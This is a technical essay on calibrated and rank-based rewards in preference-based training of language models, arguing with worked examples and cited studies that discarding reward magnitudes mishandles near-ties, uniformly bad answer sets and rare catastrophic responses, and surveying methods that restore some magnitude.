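Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores is the log-odds that people prefer the higher-scoring one, so they are nearly indifferent at a gap of 0.01 and almost unanimous at a gap of 10. Calibration discards this information. Without ties, the calibrated rewards of two responses differ by the share of reference responses that score between them. If that share is a tenth, the rewards differ by 0.1 whether the scores differ by 0.01 or by 10. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by 2.7 either way.

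### Prompts where the responses barely differ

Suppose reference scores are normally distributed on two prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.01 on the first and 3 on the second. Training on calibrated rewards at β = 0.1 moves the policy 1.3 nats from the reference on both prompts, and on both it wins 90% of comparisons under the reward model. If the scores are correct log-odds, people would prefer the new response only 50.4% of the time on the first prompt, but nearly 90% on the second. The policy has therefore moved just as far on the first prompt for a barely noticeable improvement.

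Such small differences may also be mostly noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true utility plus noise, which GRPO magnifies when it divides by a small standard deviation. With a Bradley-Terry-style reward, removing the division improved win rates on two chat benchmarks and made the outputs more varied. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum variance of GRPO's gradient estimate on a prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards for that prompt. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that training was more stable without the division when rewards were highly concentrated. These results concern standardisation, but ranking continuous scores also gives every prompt the same spread, so it should have the same weakness.

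### The best of a bad set

Suppose all four reference answers to a medical question recommend a dangerous dose. The least dangerous one has a calibrated reward of 0.875, the same as the best of four excellent answers to another question. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) object to direct alignment methods on these grounds in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*. They say that a model trained without reward scores favours preferred responses even when they are low-quality, and needlessly unlearns good responses that were only slightly worse than the preferred ones.

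Ranks don't show whether the best response to a prompt is any good. Raw scores do only if they have an absolute meaning, as numerical ratings and test pass rates do. Scores from a Bradley-Terry model don't, because their offset on each prompt is arbitrary. A developer with absolute scores can skip a prompt whose best response is poor, as ReST's fixed threshold does. If she keeps only the ranks and fine-tunes on the top response to each prompt, she will train on poor responses too. For example, if every response to a prompt recommends a dangerous dose, she trains the model to recommend the least dangerous one.

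### Catastrophic responses

Suppose five equally likely reference responses score −1,000, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their quantile rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the same as if the worst response scored 0. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy returns the −1,000 response 1.2% of the time, and its average score is −8.2. Training on raw scores with β = 1 moves the policy about as far from the reference (0.66 nats instead of 0.61), but the policy practically never returns that response and its average score is 3.5.

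The logarithm penalises low ranks more heavily, but it gives a dull response and a dangerous one the same penalty if they have the same rank. A smaller β makes the dangerous response rarer, but it also moves the policy further from the reference policy on every prompt, including those where the worst response is harmless.

### Winning often and losing badly

Suppose a new policy beats the reference by 1 point in 90% of comparisons and loses by 20 points in the other 10%. Its win rate is 90%, but the average change in reward is

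0.9 · 1 − 0.1 · 20 = −1.1.

A developer would choose this policy if they cared about the win rate but reject it if they cared about average reward. As Beirami and colleagues note, the win rate depends on the reward only through the calibrated reward, so the size of a loss can't affect the win rate.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026), a study of reinforcement learning from comparisons alone, uses the same numbers in a proof. One action always scores 0, and the other scores 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. Training on comparisons favours the second action, even though its average score is lower, at −1.1.

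This result depends on the outcome being random. Yu also proves that when every action has a fixed reward, a policy is stable only if all its actions have the highest reward. A reward model gives each response a fixed score, so in principle training can suppress only the responses that score −20. It can't if the same response sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails badly, as a program might when it runs on different inputs. A similar problem arises if the policy learns a general habit, such as guessing confidently, that usually helps but occasionally does great harm.

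Standardising rewards within a group doesn't solve the problem either. In Yu's experiments, GRPO chose the risky action, which has the lower average reward, in all 20 runs, and only unstandardised rewards led to the right choice. In a group of eight with four samples of each action, there is a 66% chance that no sample scores −20, and the four samples of the risky action then have a total advantage of +4. There is a 29% chance that exactly one sample scores −20, but that score also inflates the standard deviation, so the total is only −1.3. Averaged over groups, the update therefore favours the risky action.

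### What best-of-n gains from each extra sample

Best-of-n selects by order alone, but how much the selection improves the answer depends on magnitudes. Let Q(u) be the reference quantile function on a prompt, meaning the score at quantile u. The winner's quantile has density n·u^(n−1), so the expected best-of-n score is

∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

Suppose the reference scores on two prompts both average 1. The scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2 on one prompt and exponentially distributed on the other.

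| n | Win rate on both prompts | Expected best score, even spread | Expected best score, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 1.60 | 2.08 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.88 | 3.38 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 1.97 | 4.74 |

Going from 16 to 64 samples adds 0.09 on the first prompt and 1.36 on the second, but the win rates are identical. A developer who knows only the ranks can't tell which prompt would benefit more from the extra computation. The optimal policy for max@k on raw rewards varies between prompts for the same reason.

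Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, use this integral to explain why some trained image generators benefit less from repeated sampling. Let ΔQ(u) be the amount by which training raises the score at quantile u, averaged over prompts. The improvement in the best of N images is then

∫₀¹ ΔQ(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

All quantiles count equally when N = 1, but only the very top matters when N is large. Wang and Ying tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval2, a set of difficult prompts that combine several objects and attributes. They generated 128 images per prompt and used a vision-language model to score how well each image matched the prompt. FlowGRPO is a version of GRPO for this kind of image generator, and QUPO is Wang and Ying's method.

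| Model | 1 image | Best of 16 | Best of 32 | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.180 | 0.498 | 0.568 | 0.685 |
| FlowGRPO | 0.235 | 0.507 | 0.566 | 0.666 |
| QUPO | 0.229 | 0.533 | 0.596 | 0.700 |

FlowGRPO improved typical images but made the rare excellent ones worse, so the untrained model overtook it by the time each model had generated 32 images. Three other training methods showed the same reversal. On text rendering, the gains from training shrank as the number of images grew but stayed positive, and on a test of human preferences they hardly changed.

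QUPO maximises a weighted sum of best-of-k rewards for several values of k. It credits each image by how much that image raises the expected maximum, so an image that wins by a wide margin gets more credit than one that barely wins. At 128 images, QUPO scored only slightly higher than the untrained model, and on a second benchmark, ConceptMix, the two scored almost the same (0.856 and 0.854). The main results use the same score to select images and to measure success, which favours methods that rely on magnitudes.

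### Experiments that keep the values

The most direct case for keeping reward values in language-model training comes from Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Forget Your Reward Values*. If three responses score 5, 1.1 and 1, a method that uses only the order may separate the last two as strongly as the first two. Their method, value-based calibration (VCB), instead makes the gap in log-probabilities proportional to the gap in scores. For each pair of responses, its loss is

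[γ log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − γ log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) − (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/s(x)]²,

where s(x) is the standard deviation of the scores on the prompt and γ plays the role of β. Apart from the division by s(x), this is REBEL's loss. Mao and colleagues derive it by giving each prompt its own KL coefficient, γ·s(x). They compare every pair among 8 or 16 sampled responses and give more weight to the pairs that the policy fits worst.

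They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts, and compared VCB with DPO, PPO, RRHF and SLiC. DPO was the strongest competitor. These are VCB's results against it:

| Judge | Dialogue: win / tie / loss | Summaries: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Public reward model | 58.7% / – / 41.3% | 56.4% / – / 43.6% |
| Two doctoral students | 37.5% / 32.0% / 30.5% | 45.5% / 26.0% / 28.5% |

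With GPT-4 as the judge, VCB's wins exceeded its losses by 6.5 percentage points on dialogue and 20.9 on summaries. Mao and colleagues suggest that the lead was larger on summaries because the reward model was more accurate there (73.3%, versus 67.8% on dialogue). This is plausible, since methods that use magnitudes should depend more on good scores, but two datasets are too few to establish it.

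The comparison with DPO doesn't isolate the effect of the values, because VCB also uses a squared loss and weights pairs differently. The QRPO experiments suggest that keeping the values doesn't help, since QRPO's ranks did better than REBEL's raw score gaps. With γ = 0.05, VCB's target for a gap of one standard deviation also requires multiplying the odds by e^20, or about 485 million, which a single epoch of training probably can't approach. The results therefore don't show that matching the exact proportions matters.

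VCB also discards part of the magnitude. Dividing by s(x) keeps the relative spacing within a prompt but removes differences in scale between prompts, so VCB still treats near-identical responses as if they differed substantially. One extreme score can also shrink the differences between the others. With scores of −1,000, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the standard deviation is 401, so even at γ = 0.05 the ratio of target to reference probability is only 16% higher for the best response than for the one that scores 1.

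### Do the scores measure importance?

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that the problem starts when developers collect the data. They compare two improvements, one that corrects an obvious spelling mistake and one that replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the improved answer in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns the two improvements similar reward gaps. These gaps measure how consistently people choose a response, which may be a poor indication of how much the choice matters.

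They also prove that no algorithm trained only on ordinal comparisons can always select the model a developer would most prefer. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, and each is better on one of them. Two developers can agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons are identical, so the algorithm selects the same model for both developers, even though they prefer different ones. The proof covers training on raw Bradley-Terry scores as well as on ranks.

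A similar problem arises when people disagree. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that two populations can produce the same win probabilities even though their total welfare differs. For example, suppose two thirds of people prefer answer A by 1 unit and the rest prefer answer B by 3 units. If each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, A wins 50.3% of comparisons, although B is better by a third of a unit on average. A population in which everyone prefers A by 0.013 units would produce the same win rate.

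Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with another. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements from five labellers, who said each took roughly 6% to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison. The researchers then trained on these amounts with a squared loss like REBEL's, a method they call cardinal DPO (CDPO).

In a small test, labellers compared two models that differed on only three prompts. CDPO favoured the labeller's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In a simulation with exact reward gaps as labels, CDPO's average reward was 50% higher than DPO's. The simulation shows how useful accurate magnitudes can be, but real labels are noisier.

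With the payment data and a Mistral-7B model, CDPO and DPO chose the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When the researchers weighted each pair by what people would pay, CDPO scored 56.7% and DPO 52.8%. On pairs that differed mainly in style, CDPO did worse than DPO (55.6% against 66.7%), as one would expect if it gives priority to important differences. Both models lost nearly every comparison with GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, though CDPO's win rate of 5.9% was well above DPO's 3.8%.

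Asking for a rating of preference strength is simpler. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) turns such ratings into margins for DPO, which by default are proportional to the rating. This assumes that the ratings are equally spaced, and Whitfill and Slocum object that a rating of 5 needn't mean five times as much as a rating of 1. *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models to learn preference strength, argues that developers also need a separate metric for it, because a model can predict every order correctly without containing any information about how strong each preference is.

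### Reasons to drop magnitudes anyway

Comparisons may be more reliable than scores. Yu found that language-model judges were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate when they compared two outcomes than when they scored each one separately, and the gap was larger for the stronger judge. Across six reinforcement learning environments, replacing numerical returns with comparisons at the same level of detail did not detectably reduce performance. But comparisons did not match PPO with numerical rewards on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. In language-model training, GOPO, which replaces standardised rewards with ranks, did at least about as well as GRPO in most tests, so the spacing of the scores can't have helped much there.

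A developer may also want rewards to have the same spread on every prompt. Mao and colleagues divide by s(x) to stabilise training, and Matrenok and colleagues value quantiles partly because β then means the same thing in every domain. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends GRPO's division, arguing that it adapts the gradient to the local curvature of the objective.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) analyses how GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation affects training with pass/fail rewards. In large groups, GRPO in effect maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the pass rate on a prompt. This equalises the variance of the estimate across prompts, but it makes a small improvement at a pass rate of 2% count 3.6 times as much as the same improvement at 50%. Calibrated rewards with half credit for ties avoid this weighting because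 a pass and a failure always differ by ½.

### Putting some of the magnitude back

**Weighting prompts by spread** restores differences in scale between prompts. The developer could multiply the calibrated reward by the prompt's spread, s(x), which is equivalent to dividing β by s(x). In the earlier example, the standard deviation is 0.11 for the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and 5.6 for −5, 0, 5 and 10. At β = 0.1, training would then multiply the odds of the best response over the worst by 2.3 on the first prompt and by about 10¹⁸ on the second. This brings back the problem that calibration solved, so the weights need a cap. Capping them at 1 would reduce the second factor to about 1,800. A reward-hacking outlier can also inflate the standard deviation, so the interquartile range is a safer measure of spread.

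Alternatively, the developer can multiply both the reward and the KL penalty by the weight. The optimal policy on each prompt stays the same, and the weight affects only which prompts take priority when the model can't fit them all. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* tests a related scheme that draws prompts with probability proportional to an estimate of s(x) and divides each gradient by s(x). On average the two factors cancel, so prompts regain the relative weight they would have without normalisation, while no single update becomes very large. Batches then rarely include prompts that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. None of these weights can be used to identify a prompt whose answers are all bad, since s(x) measures only how much they differ.

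**Transforming the quantile** changes the shape of the rewards but can't restore each prompt's scale. The quantiles of reference responses are uniformly distributed on every prompt, so any fixed function Φ gives every prompt the same reward distribution. For example, an inverse normal function would make the rewards bell-shaped even on a prompt whose raw scores formed two clusters, and would spread them just as widely on a prompt whose raw scores barely differed. Recovering the original magnitudes would require applying each prompt's own quantile function Q, which turns the quantile back into the raw score. The transformation that Matrenok and colleagues derive for win-rate max@k has the same limitation.

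A developer can target catastrophic responses by controlling the tail of the reward distribution directly. In *Beyond Expectations*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) introduce quantile-guided alignment, which lets the developer specify the improvement she wants at chosen quantiles of one or more rewards, then adds terms to the reward to enforce these targets. They report better quality in the targeted tails on conversation and programming tasks, with overall performance maintained. These quantiles are score levels in the policy's output distribution, so they keep the units of the score, unlike calibrated rewards.

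A target at a single quantile can still miss rarer disasters. If one response in 1,000 does 10,000 units of harm, the harm at the worst 1% mark needn't change, but the average harm over the worst 1% of responses rises by about 1,000 units. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) uses risk measures that average harm scores across quantiles with different weights, so they can reflect such a response. Its method produced less harmful responses than Safe-RLHF, an earlier method that constrains the average harm score, and was about as helpful. Both approaches need a score that separates catastrophic responses from merely bad ones, and pairwise preferences alone may not supply it.
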